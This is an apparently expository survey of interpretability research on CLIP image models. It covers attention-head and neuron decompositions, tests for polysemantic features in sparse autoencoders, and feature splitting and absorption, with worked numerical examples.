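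*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) measured these contributions by replacing them with their average over many images. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the large ViT-L-14 model only from 75.3% to 74.1%. The early attention layers also had little direct effect. Most of the direct contribution to the embedding comes from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total in this model.

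The TextSpan algorithm describes a head by searching a pool of 3,498 short descriptions for the one along whose direction the head's output varies most between images. It then removes the component along that direction from the outputs and the other descriptions, and repeats the search. Accuracy was 72.8% when 60 descriptions per head replaced the heads' full outputs and averages replaced the outputs of the rest of the model.

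For some heads, the top descriptions all concern one property, such as color, texture, number or place. A head produces a vector, so a color head can distinguish red from yellow, which a single neuron can't do. The role of other heads is unclear. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some may not have one, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right ones, or that several heads may make sense only when considered together.

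They tested the labels on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where models tend to rely on the background. Replacing the location heads' outputs with their averages raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% in the best of five trials with ten random heads. The location labels therefore predicted the effect of changing the model.

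In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) later checked whether a head's descriptions share a theme. They had ChatGPT name what each head's top five descriptions had in common. The head's score was the number of those descriptions that three language models all agreed fitted the name. A "people" head scored five. A "letters" head scored three, because its descriptions also included a swirling eddy and an awe-inspiring sky.

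In one ViT-B-16 model, disabling the heads that scored five cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photos, from 68.2% to 51.7%, while disabling those that scored zero or one only cut it to 65.4%. There are exceptions, such as a ViT-B-16 trained on LAION, where disabling the low-scoring heads hurt performance more on a similar test. A low score is also hard to interpret because it can result from a mixed head, a poor name or a gap in the pool of descriptions.

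Even when the descriptions of an attention head are consistent, more than one label can fit them. *DeAR* (2026), a paper on adapting models like CLIP to new tasks, uses TextSpan to find heads for color, shape, texture, objects and locations. The descriptions of its example "shape" head include herringbone and polka dots, which might equally be called textures.

### From a neuron to the output

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measure what they call a neuron's second-order effect, which is its effect on the output through all later attention heads. They use this measure because the MLPs contribute little to the output directly, so TextSpan's approach of describing direct contributions doesn't work for neurons. Removing a neuron doesn't reveal much either, because other neurons often make up for the loss.

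The path has three steps:

1. On token $i$ of image $I$, neuron $n$ has activation $p_i(I)$. It adds a fixed vector $w_n$ to the token, multiplied by that activation.
2. A later head $h$ copies information from token $i$ to the class token with attention weight $a_i^h(I)$, and transforms it by a fixed matrix $W^h$.
3. The final projection $P$ turns the result into a vector in the shared space of images and text.

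Adding up all tokens and all later heads gives the second-order effect:

$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_h\sum_i p_i(I)\,a_i^h(I)\;P\,W^h w_n.$$

Only the activation and the attention weight depend on the image. Each head therefore sends the neuron's signal along a fixed direction, $P\,W^h w_n$, and the image determines how much of the signal goes along each direction. The formula leaves out the neuron's influence on other neurons and on where the heads attend.

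Gandelsman and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ViT-B-32, a model with 12 layers. The effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10. When they replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations instead, accuracy fell only to 52.3%, because later parts of the model compensated. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

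They then approximated each neuron's effect by a single direction $r_n$:

$$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n.$$

Here $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect, and $x_n(I)$ is a number that depends on the image. The vector $r_n$ is the direction along which the neuron's effects varied most, among the images where those effects were largest. Using this approximation for a whole layer barely changed ImageNet accuracy, but it does discard information, because one direction explained only 48% of the variance in layer 9.

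The last step puts the direction into words, by writing it as a weighted sum of text vectors:

$$r_n\approx\sum_j\gamma_j\,t_j.$$

Here $t_j$ is CLIP's vector for text $j$, and only a few of the weights $\gamma_j$ are nonzero. The candidate texts were either up to 30,000 common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm, selected the texts one at a time to improve the fit. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original.

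That is a long list for a vector with 512 coordinates, and with so many candidates, the algorithm could probably approximate many vectors that have no clear meaning. The match between the top few texts and the images on which the neuron had its largest effects is more convincing. For neuron 4 in layer 9, the top words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which all fit winter. For neuron 2914, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top images showed both cars and boats.

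### Does sharing a neuron cause mistakes?

A neuron can push the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet" without the two concepts interfering, as with the rotated pair of cellphone and ruler. Another neuron can cancel the push towards "cabriolet" whenever the photo shows a yacht.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether such interference occurs in CLIP. They used the text descriptions of neurons to find concepts that shared neurons with a wrong class, then generated images that combined those concepts with an object of the right class. CLIP misclassified these images more often than images made the same way from randomly chosen neurons, and more often than images based on words whose vectors resembled the difference between the two classes.

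This is causal evidence of mixing, because the researchers used the neurons to predict which concepts would mislead the model, added those concepts to images, and saw the predicted errors more often than in the controls. If other neurons had always cancelled the unwanted effects, knowing which concepts shared neurons would not have helped them predict the errors. The experiment doesn't isolate individual neurons, since adding an object to an image affects many of them. Most of the images also failed to fool CLIP, so the cancellation seems to work much of the time.

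Attention heads can separate some of the concepts that a neuron mixes. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet version of CLIP, where dozens of attention heads combine the neurons into the image embedding. Describing each neuron's effect by one direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four directions gave 70.0%. Using one direction for each pair of a neuron and a head kept the full 70.7%, as expected, because each head multiplies a given neuron's signal by a fixed vector. These pairs can also be narrower in meaning than the neurons themselves. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its path through one head mattered most for clothing with butterflies on it.

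Many pairs are still polysemantic. Bu and Gandelsman report that far more pairs than neurons have top images that look alike, but they compare raw counts, and there are dozens of times as many pairs as neurons.

### What the strongest images leave out

Most of these studies rely partly on the images that activate a neuron most, which can make the neuron look less polysemantic than it is. Suppose a neuron responds to 500 photos of cellphones with an average strength of 10 and to 500 photos of rulers with an average of 9, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Rulers make up half of the photos, but on average only about 5% of the ten that activate the neuron most. If the average for rulers were 7, the top ten would almost certainly include no rulers.

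The images that activate a neuron most strongly don't always show what it usually responds to. Goh and colleagues found an example in what they call the East Africa neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. They labelled more than 400 images across its range of activation without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity.

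Showing more images per neuron reveals more of the concepts it responds to. Gandelsman and colleagues displayed each neuron's top ten images from a set of about 5,000. If a neuron matters for 2% of the set, those ten are only a tenth of the 100 relevant images. When they displayed the top 50, concepts appeared that were missing from the neuron's four main descriptions.

Sampling images across the whole range of activation shows what share of the images at a given activation contain Trump, but not what share of all Trump images activate the neuron. Images that contain a rare concept but don't activate the neuron are easy to miss among the huge number of images with activations near zero. Goh and colleagues therefore also searched the web for photos of particular people giving speeches and measured how strongly each person's photos activated the neuron.

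Top images can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is, because images that seem unrelated may share a visual property. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, one neuron responded to both cars and cat heads. Goh and colleagues concluded that it detected two separate things, rather than something headlights and cats' eyes have in common, because feature visualization produced a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car.

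The property shared by the images that activate a neuron can also be abstract. The image descriptions for neuron 2914 include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a motorhome. The neuron may partly represent luxury, though that wouldn't explain the motorhome.

Even when a neuron's top images all show the same thing, they may not reveal which aspect of it the neuron responds to. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) makes this point about the latents of sparse autoencoders. A latent labeled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of its fur.

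## How can mixed concepts be detected in a sparse autoencoder?

A dictionary for CLIP can contain almost 50,000 latents, too many for people to inspect one by one, so researchers use automatic tests for mixed concepts. Some tests check whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. Others measure how much two latents overlap, or compare a latent's activations with human labels for the inputs. Every test misses some kinds of mixing, and some also give poor scores to latents that aren't mixed.

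### Comparing the images that activate a latent

Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced the MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They pass $N$ images through a separate image encoder, which acts as the judge, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair. For each latent, they rescale the activations so that the lowest across all images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $\tilde{a}_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is

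$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m}.$$

This is an average similarity in which a pair counts for more if both images activate the latent strongly. Images with a rescaled activation of zero have no effect. (The formula in a preprint of the same paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That formula can't produce the scores near 1 that the paper reports, because most images don't activate a given latent.)

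Clarity, a measure from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), leaves out the weights. It takes a set $V$ of vectors for images that strongly activate a feature and averages the similarity of all pairs:

$$\text{Clarity}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|(|V|-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i, v_j).$$

Suppose a latent responds to two photos of dogs and two of cars. The judge gives a similarity of 0.9 to two photos of the same kind and 0.2 to a dog and a car. Two of the six pairs are of the same kind, so Clarity is $(2\times0.9+4\times0.2)/6 = 0.43$.

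Now suppose the latent's activation is 1 on the dogs, 0.1 on the cars and 0 on every other image in the test set. The dog pair has a weight of 1, each mixed pair 0.1 and the car pair 0.01, so the MonoSemanticity score is

$$\frac{1\times0.9+4\times0.1\times0.2+0.01\times0.9}{1+0.4+0.01} = 0.70.$$

The weighting therefore partly hides the latent's response to cars. The other images affect the score here only by setting the minimum activation to 0. If the four photos were the whole test set, the rescaling would turn 0.1 into 0, and the score would be 0.9, as if the latent didn't respond to cars at all.

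With many photos of each kind, the score is roughly $0.9-1.4\,q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the latent's total activation that comes from cars. If cars are as common as dogs but activate the latent a tenth as strongly, $q$ is 0.09 and the score is 0.78. If cars are ten times as common as dogs and activate the latent just as weakly as before, $q$ is 0.5 and the score falls to 0.55. A weak second concept is easy to miss unless it is much more common than the first.

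Clarity counts every image in its set equally, so the result depends on which images researchers include. In the example, Clarity is 0.43 with all four photos but 0.9 with only the two that activate the latent most.

### Mixed or just broad?

An average similarity can't distinguish a latent for two narrow concepts from a latent for one broad concept. If a latent responds to animals in general, and any two of its photos have a similarity of 0.43, it has the same Clarity as the latent for dogs and cars.

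Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on images from iNaturalist, a collection of photos of living things labelled by species. In this type of autoencoder, the first few latents are trained to reconstruct the activation alone, then together with a larger group, and so on, which encourages the first latents to represent broad concepts. The first three latents had a mean MonoSemanticity score of 0.06, while the last and largest group had a mean of 0.24. The early latents may well be more mixed, but they would also score lower if each represented a single broad group of species.

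*SemanticLens* has a separate measure of polysemanticity that helps with this problem. It divides the image vectors into $h$ groups $V^{(1)},\dots,V^{(h)}$, adds up the vectors in each group, and compares the sums:

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1-\text{Clarity}\Big(\Big\{\sum_{v\in V^{(i)}}v \;:\; i=1,\dots,h\Big\}\Big).$$

For the two dogs and two cars, the two sums have a cosine similarity of 0.21, so the measure is 0.79. For the latent that responds to animals in general, any division into two pairs gives sums with a similarity of 0.60, so the measure is 0.40. Four photos with pairwise similarities of 0.9 would give a measure of 0.05. The paper also describes an alternative measure, the rise in Clarity within each group, but this agreed less well with people's judgments.

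### Do latents score higher than neurons?

Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photos, then scored neurons and latents using DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. In every layer they tested, CLIP's best neuron scored only 0.01. In CLIP's final embedding, the best latent scored 0.57 in a BatchTopK dictionary no wider than the embedding, and 0.82 in a Matryoshka dictionary of the same width. In SigLIP's last layer, the best latent scored 0.83 and the best neuron 0.01.

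Wider dictionaries had better best scores, but their mean scores rose and then fell. These are the results for Matryoshka dictionaries on CLIP's final embedding, with about 20 latents active per image:

| Width of dictionary | Best score | Mean score | Worst score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no autoencoder | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| same as embedding | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 66.8% |
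| 4 times | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 74.1% |
| 16 times | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 77.6% |
| 64 times | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 78.2% |

The widest dictionary has 49,152 latents, so a latent is active on about 23 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos on average, and many must be active on fewer. If a latent is active on just two photos, its score is the similarity of that one pair. That score could be close to 1 for near-duplicates and below zero for unrelated photos, which may be why the best and worst scores both become more extreme as width increases. The best score in a wide dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary separates concepts well. The number of high-scoring latents is more informative, and Pach and colleagues found that it kept rising with width even as their share fell.

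Allowing fewer active latents also raised the scores. The mean score was 0.37 with one active latent per image, 0.19 with 10, 0.16 with 20 and 0.07 with 50. But with one latent, the reconstruction explained only 31.3% of the variance in CLIP's activations, compared with 74.9% with 50. An autoencoder with one active latent per image essentially sorts images into clusters, so its latents can have high scores even though it discards most of what CLIP represents about each image.

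The comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons because CLIP's neurons have nonzero activations on practically every image, and after rescaling, most images fall in the middle of the range. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on every dog photo and 0.5 on nearly everything else, and 1% of photos show dogs. Pairs of dog photos then carry only 0.04% of the total weight. If two dog photos have a similarity of 0.9 and other pairs average 0.0135, the neuron scores 0.014, even though every photo that strongly activates it shows a dog. Subtracting 0.5 from its activations and setting negative values to zero would raise the score to 0.9.

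The reported scores suggest that this happens in practice. Neurons in CLIP's final embedding had a mean score of 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002, and that mean is probably just the average similarity of two random photos. Latents scored clearly higher. Being active on few images can't explain the difference, because a small random set of photos would also score about 0.0135. Latents therefore respond to images that are more alike than random ones. Showing that they are also more monosemantic than neurons would require a comparison with neurons whose activations have a similar threshold.

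### Do people agree with the score?

To check the score, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one feature. Participants picked the grid whose images looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Each of the 1,000 pairs of features received three answers, and the majority decided the result. The features came from CLIP's last layer, two autoencoders trained on that layer, and one trained on SigLIP's last layer.

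People chose the feature with the higher MonoSemanticity score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 100% when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, 66% when they differed by 0.1 to 0.2 (according to the preprint's appendix), and 56.6% when they differed by less than 0.1, where guessing would give 50%. Small differences are common within one dictionary because the scores typically have a standard deviation below 0.2. The score is therefore more useful for comparing whole dictionaries or finding the best and worst latents than for ranking two typical latents.

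The study also can't show whether the score detects a weak second concept, because a latent's top 16 photos are likely to show only the stronger one.

### How much do latents overlap?

Each latent in a dictionary could respond to only one concept, while the latents still affect one another. A simple test is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, $\rho_{ij} = d_i\cdot d_j$. Another is co-activation, the fraction $\pi_{ij}$ of inputs on which both latents are active. Costa and Tolooshams combine the two with activation strength in their measure of effective interference:

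$$I_{ij} = (d_i\cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j] = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the activations, and $M_{ij}$ is the average of their product on the inputs where both latents are active. Some invented pairs show how the parts combine:

| Pair of latents | Cosine | Active together | Mean product | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cellphone and parrot | 0.5 | never | – | 0 |
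| dog and leash | 0.1 | 2% of images | 5 | 0.01 |
| dog and wolf | 0.5 | 0.1% of images | 20 | 0.01 |

The cellphone and parrot latents score zero despite their large overlap, because the overlap never affects a reconstruction. The other two pairs have equal scores for different reasons, so Costa and Tolooshams recommend also examining the three factors separately.

Effective interference measures how two latents combine in the reconstruction. If both are active at strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the squared length of their sum is 2. With a cosine of 0.5 it is 3, and with a cosine of −0.5 it is 1. Costa and Tolooshams call the interference constructive when it is positive and destructive when it is negative, but we can't tell from the sign whether the reconstruction is accurate or whether a person could name the latents.

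Costa and Tolooshams ran their main experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the total overlap between decoder directions increased, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Someone who looked only at cosines would have concluded that the latents were interfering more. Costa and Tolooshams explain the difference by saying that training pushes directions apart mainly when their latents are active together.

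Overlap between decoder directions doesn't have to cause false readings, because most autoencoders read each latent with an encoder direction that is separate from its decoder direction. Suppose one latent has the decoder direction (1, 0) and another has (0.5, 0.87), so their cosine is 0.5. If the encoder reads the first latent with the direction (1, −0.58), it gets 1 from the first latent's decoder direction and about 0 from the second's. Costa and Tolooshams found a similar pattern in autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder directions. Pairs of latents that were often or strongly active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but each latent's encoder direction had little overlap with the other's decoder direction. Comparing encoder directions with other latents' decoder directions is therefore a better way to find false readings than comparing decoder directions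 with each other.

Costa and Tolooshams also tested autoencoders on other language models and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but not on CLIP. Applying their measure to CLIP would take many images. In a dictionary of 12,288 latents with 20 active per image, the average pair is active together on about 2.5 images in a million. Most pairs would never be active together on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, so a score of zero could mean that the test set was too small. Editing a latent in a pair that scores zero may still be unsafe, because the edit can create combinations that never occur naturally.

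Another way to compare latents is to check whether the same images activate them. Pach and colleagues collected the 16 ImageNet training photos that most strongly activated each of about 12,000 latents. Only 16,000 of 75 million pairs of latents shared a photo, which they take as evidence that the latents represent different concepts. However, picking 16 photos at random for each latent from ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photos would produce about 15,000 such pairs. The test is good at finding near-duplicates, and they found 20 pairs that shared more than half of their photos, but two latents could easily represent the same concept without sharing any of their top 16 photos.

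None of these measures can detect two concepts inside one latent. If a dictionary has a single latent for cellphones and rulers, there is no second latent for it to overlap with. Costa and Tolooshams also warn that effective interference changes when one latent splits into several or absorbs part of another, so it can't identify those problems by itself.

### Tests with labelled concepts

If people have labelled the inputs, researchers can check directly which concepts activate a latent. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) did this for two language models, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, using labels that included parts of speech, emotions and news topics.

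They first listed, for each concept, the 80 neurons or latents with the highest average activation. In Gemma, about 38% of the top neurons were shared by all four parts of speech. The share fell to about 18% in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and was lower still in one with about 65,000. This test ignores how strongly a latent responds to each concept, so they also measured how much the activations differ between concepts.

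Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a latent's activations on inputs with label $i$, out of $k$ labels, and let $\bar{f}$ be the average of these distributions. With $H$ for entropy in bits, the separability of the latent is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar{f})-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

This is a rescaled version of the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much distributions differ. It is 0 if the latent's activations have the same distribution for every label, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For example, if a latent activates at the same fixed value on 90% of dog photos and 10% of car photos, and is inactive on the rest, $D$ is 0.73. If it activates on 50% of the car photos instead of 10%, $D$ falls to 0.38.

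The average separability of all latents was higher than that of Gemma's own neurons on all five datasets. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, it rose from 0.405 for neurons to 0.621 in the smaller dictionary and 0.680 in the larger one. The increase was smaller on the emotion labels, from 0.322 to 0.431 and 0.446.

A latent can have high separability and still respond to more than one concept. If its activation is always 1 on dogs and 0.1 on cars, $D$ is 1, because one can tell from the activation alone which of the two is present. $D$ would also be 1 if the activations were always 1 and 0.9. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a latent may still count as monosemantic, since one can tell its concepts apart. But this works only if each concept always appears at the same strength. A faint dog could produce the same activation as a prominent car, and a photo with both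 could produce a different value.

Low separability doesn't show that a latent is mixed, either. A latent for snow might respond equally often to photos of dogs and cars, and would score 0 even if it responded only to snow. The researchers also set the score to 1 whenever all of a latent's activations come from inputs with the same label. A latent that is active on a single input therefore gets a perfect score, so the score could favour large dictionaries with many rarely active latents.

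Separability predicted how precisely researchers could edit the models. Precision here means how much more an edit reduced accuracy on its target concept than on other concepts. Across both models and their dictionaries, its correlation with separability was 0.77 when edits partly suppressed activations and 0.66 when they set activations to zero. These figures combine neurons and latents, so they partly reflect the overall difference between the two rather than differences between dictionaries.

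These results concern language models, but the same tests could be run on CLIP using ImageNet labels. A latent for blue sky might respond to images of airplanes, kites and birds, and so look polysemantic if only the objects are labeled. The tests can also only reveal mixing between concepts that have labels.

Pach and colleagues used labels to measure how broad the latents in their iNaturalist dictionary are. For every pair of a latent's top 16 photos, they found the narrowest taxonomic group that contains both species. They then averaged the depth of these groups, with kingdoms at depth 1 and families at depth 5. The average was 3.33 for the three broadest latents and 4.06 for the last group of latents. Even with perfect labels, this average can't separate broad latents from mixed ones. If eight photos show birds of one family and the other eight show mushrooms of one family, the average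 depth is about 2.3, so the latent would look like one for a single broad group between a phylum and a class.

### Can another model judge similarity?

Most coherence scores rely on another neural network to measure how similar images are, and that network can have the same flaws as the model under study. For instance, Goh and colleagues found that CLIP confuses written dollar signs with piggy banks. If a latent responds to both, a score based on CLIP may treat the images as similar and rate the latent as coherent. This could hide the mixing that researchers most want to find, because concepts that one CLIP model confuses are probably hard for other CLIP models to separate too.

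The problem is worse if the judge is also the model whose activations the autoencoder encodes. A latent is active on images whose activation vectors share a component along its encoder direction. If those vectors have length one and each has a component of 0.4 along the same direction, that component alone adds 0.16 to the similarity of every pair, whether or not the direction represents anything.

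For this reason, it matters that Pach and colleagues used DINOv2 as their main judge. When they repeated the measurements with a smaller CLIP model as the judge, the mean raw score rose from 0.01 to 0.48 for neurons in CLIP's final embedding, and from 0.23 to 0.62 for the Matryoshka latents in the dictionary four times as wide. Much of this increase is a difference in scale, since CLIP gives any two photos a fairly high similarity. If we rescale the scores so that the average neuron gets 0 and identical images get 1, the average latent gets 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP. The two judges' scores also agreed with the participants in the user study about equally often.

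These checks make it unlikely that latents score highly only because CLIP is the judge, but they don't rule out errors that both judges share. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so it may rely on appearance and give a low score to a latent that, like CLIP's spider neuron, responds to photos, drawings and written words. Participants in the user study also judged how alike the images looked, so their answers might have the same bias.

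*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that doesn't need an outside judge. It compares images by which latents are active on them. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active latents for two images, their similarity is the Tversky index, from a psychological theory of how people compare things:

$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B|+\alpha|A\setminus B|+\beta|B\setminus A|}.$$

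The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much the latents active on only one of the images lower the similarity. If each image has 20 active latents, 12 of them in common, and both constants are 0.5, the similarity is 0.6. The idea is that a latent for bird wings should often be active together with latents for beaks and feathers, whereas the latents active alongside a polysemantic one should vary more.

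This removes the need for an outside judge but makes the score depend on the rest of the dictionary. If the dictionary has separate latents for the ears, fur and paws of each breed, photos of two breeds may share few active latents, and a latent for dogs will wrongly look mixed. Conversely, a latent for both surfboards and boats may look coherent because photos of either usually activate latents for water, waves and sky.

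### Did the model or the dictionary mix them?

When a latent is mixed, the autoencoder's reconstruction error can help show whether the model or the dictionary is responsible. In the earlier example, the model stores "cellphone" and "ruler" as directions 60 degrees apart, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), and the dictionary has one latent halfway between them. The reconstruction is (0.75, 0.43) for both photos, but the error is (0.25, −0.43) for the cellphone and (−0.25, 0.43) for the ruler. If the errors for two groups of images differ consistently like this, the layer must represent a difference between them that the dictionary has lost.

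If the errors are the same, one should check whether other latents differ between the two groups. If no latents differ either, the activations must be the same, so the layer itself doesn't distinguish the two concepts.

Photos of cellphones and rulers also differ in other ways, such as their backgrounds and whether someone is holding the object. Any of these might cause a difference in the activations. Pairs of images in which only the object changes would make the test much more convincing and remove the need for a judge of similarity.

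The tests can also detect different kinds of mixing. None of them checks whether a latent that responds to images of dogs also responds to the word "dog", or whether a second autoencoder trained from different starting weights would learn the same latents.

| Test | Several concepts in one latent | Weak second concept in a latent | Overlap between latents | One concept spread over several latents |
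|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | yes, but broad concepts also score low | only if it is common | no | no |
| Clarity | yes, but broad concepts also score low | only if its images are in the set | no | no |
| Grouping the images (SemanticLens) | yes, and better at telling mixed from broad | only if its images are in the set | no | no |
| Shared active latents (Tversky index) | yes, if the concepts appear in different contexts | depends on what counts as active | no | no |
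| Decoder cosine | no | no | yes, even if the latents are never active together | only if the directions are similar |
| Effective interference | no | no | yes, if the latents are active together | no |
| Shared top images | no | no | only near-duplicates | only near-duplicates |
| Separability by label | only for labelled concepts, and not if their activations differ in strength | no, if its activations are clearly weaker | no | no |
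| Reconstruction error on matched images | yes, if the dictionary caused the mixing | yes, if the dictionary caused the mixing | no | no |

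## When does one concept spread over several features?

A dictionary can spread one concept over several latents. Most tests for latents that mix concepts do not detect this, because each latent may look monosemantic by itself. In splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one. In absorption, the broad latent remains but does not activate on cases that a narrower one covers.

### Two examples from a language model

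Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They searched autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, for latents that indicate a word's first letter. First letters make a good test because the correct answer is always known.

One dictionary had two latents for words starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this splitting a serious problem, since both latents are easy to find.

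Another dictionary had a latent that activated on most words starting with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. To find out why, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise words starting with S. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly as the main S latent, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

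Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than removing any other latent. This effect disappeared when the S direction had already been removed from the latent. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

### Why sparsity favors absorption

Suppose that 20% of images show a dog of another breed and 10% show a poodle. Every poodle is a dog, so the model represents other dogs as $w_{\text{dog}}$ and poodles as $w_{\text{dog}}+w_{\text{poodle}}$. The two directions have length one and are at right angles. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct these activations perfectly:

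| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| direction of the dog latent | $w_{\text{dog}}$ | $w_{\text{dog}}$ |
| direction of the poodle latent | $w_{\text{poodle}}$ | $(w_{\text{dog}}+w_{\text{poodle}})/\sqrt{2}$ |
| dog and poodle activations on another dog | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| dog and poodle activations on a poodle | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| expected sum of activations (L1) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
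| average number of active latents (L0) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without adding reconstruction error, so training favors it. The encoder can easily produce this pattern by using $w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{poodle}}$ as the dog latent's encoder direction, which gives 1 for other dogs and 0 for poodles.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove a more general version of this result, which also covers partial absorption. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the dog signal in poodle photos moves to the poodle latent, the two activations on a poodle sum to

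$$(1-\alpha)+\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}.$$

The sum of the activations falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at half absorption and 1.41 at full absorption, so an L1 penalty favors any increase in absorption. TopK has no such penalty, but full absorption frees one of the $k$ active latents to represent something else in the photo, such as the grass.

This argument works only because every poodle is a dog. Some photos show a leash without a dog, so a leash latent that included the dog direction would add a false dog signal to the reconstructions of those photos.

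Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with an autoencoder that had four latents and was trained on four artificial concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, each got its own latent. They then made one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The broader concept's latent stopped activating whenever the narrower concept was present, and the narrower concept's latent took on the sum of both directions. Neither a shortage of latents nor superposition could have caused this, because there were enough latents for all the concepts and no directions overlapped.

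### Measuring splitting and absorption

To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier for a concept using only the best latent, then the best two, and so on. They score each classifier by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. If adding a latent raises F1 sharply, they count the concept as split.

This measure can't always distinguish splitting from absorption. In the dog example, the dog latent alone finds two thirds of the dogs and has an F1 of 0.8. Adding the poodle latent raises F1 to 1, so the measure would count this absorption as a split. The two problems are easier to tell apart for first letters, because a latent for a single word like "short" covers only a tiny share of the words starting with S.

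The absorption rate applies the test from the "short" example to many words. It is the share of correctly classified words for which all the main latents for that letter are inactive and another latent aligned with the probe carries the information instead.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing an autoencoder's width or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

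The main published rates come from this first-letter task in language models, so they don't tell us how common absorption is in CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) mentions absorption as one possible reason why the directions of its latents aren't all at right angles, but doesn't count cases. ImageNet labels more than 100 dog breeds, so it could be used for a similar test on CLIP. One could train a probe for dogs in general, then look for breeds that the probe recognises as dogs but the main dog latents miss.

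### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders learn to reconstruct the same activation at several levels of detail. Two designs have this name, and they affect absorption differently.

Pach and colleagues used a design that discourages absorption by nesting groups of latents, so that the first group must also reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose the first group contains only the dog latent and the second adds the poodle latent. With separate latents, the first group reconstructs the dog part of each poodle photo, leaving an expected squared error of 0.1. With absorption, the dog latent does not activate on poodles, and the error is 0.2.

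Zaigrajew and colleagues, who designed their autoencoder for CLIP, nest the sets of active latents instead. All levels share one dictionary, and each level keeps a different number of the largest activations. These numbers are powers of two, up to the full width of the dictionary. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\|h-\hat{h}_i\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{h}_i$ is the reconstruction at level $i$. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal (uniform weighting) or larger for the sparser levels (reverse weighting). After training, the researchers remove the limit on active latents and keep only the ReLU.

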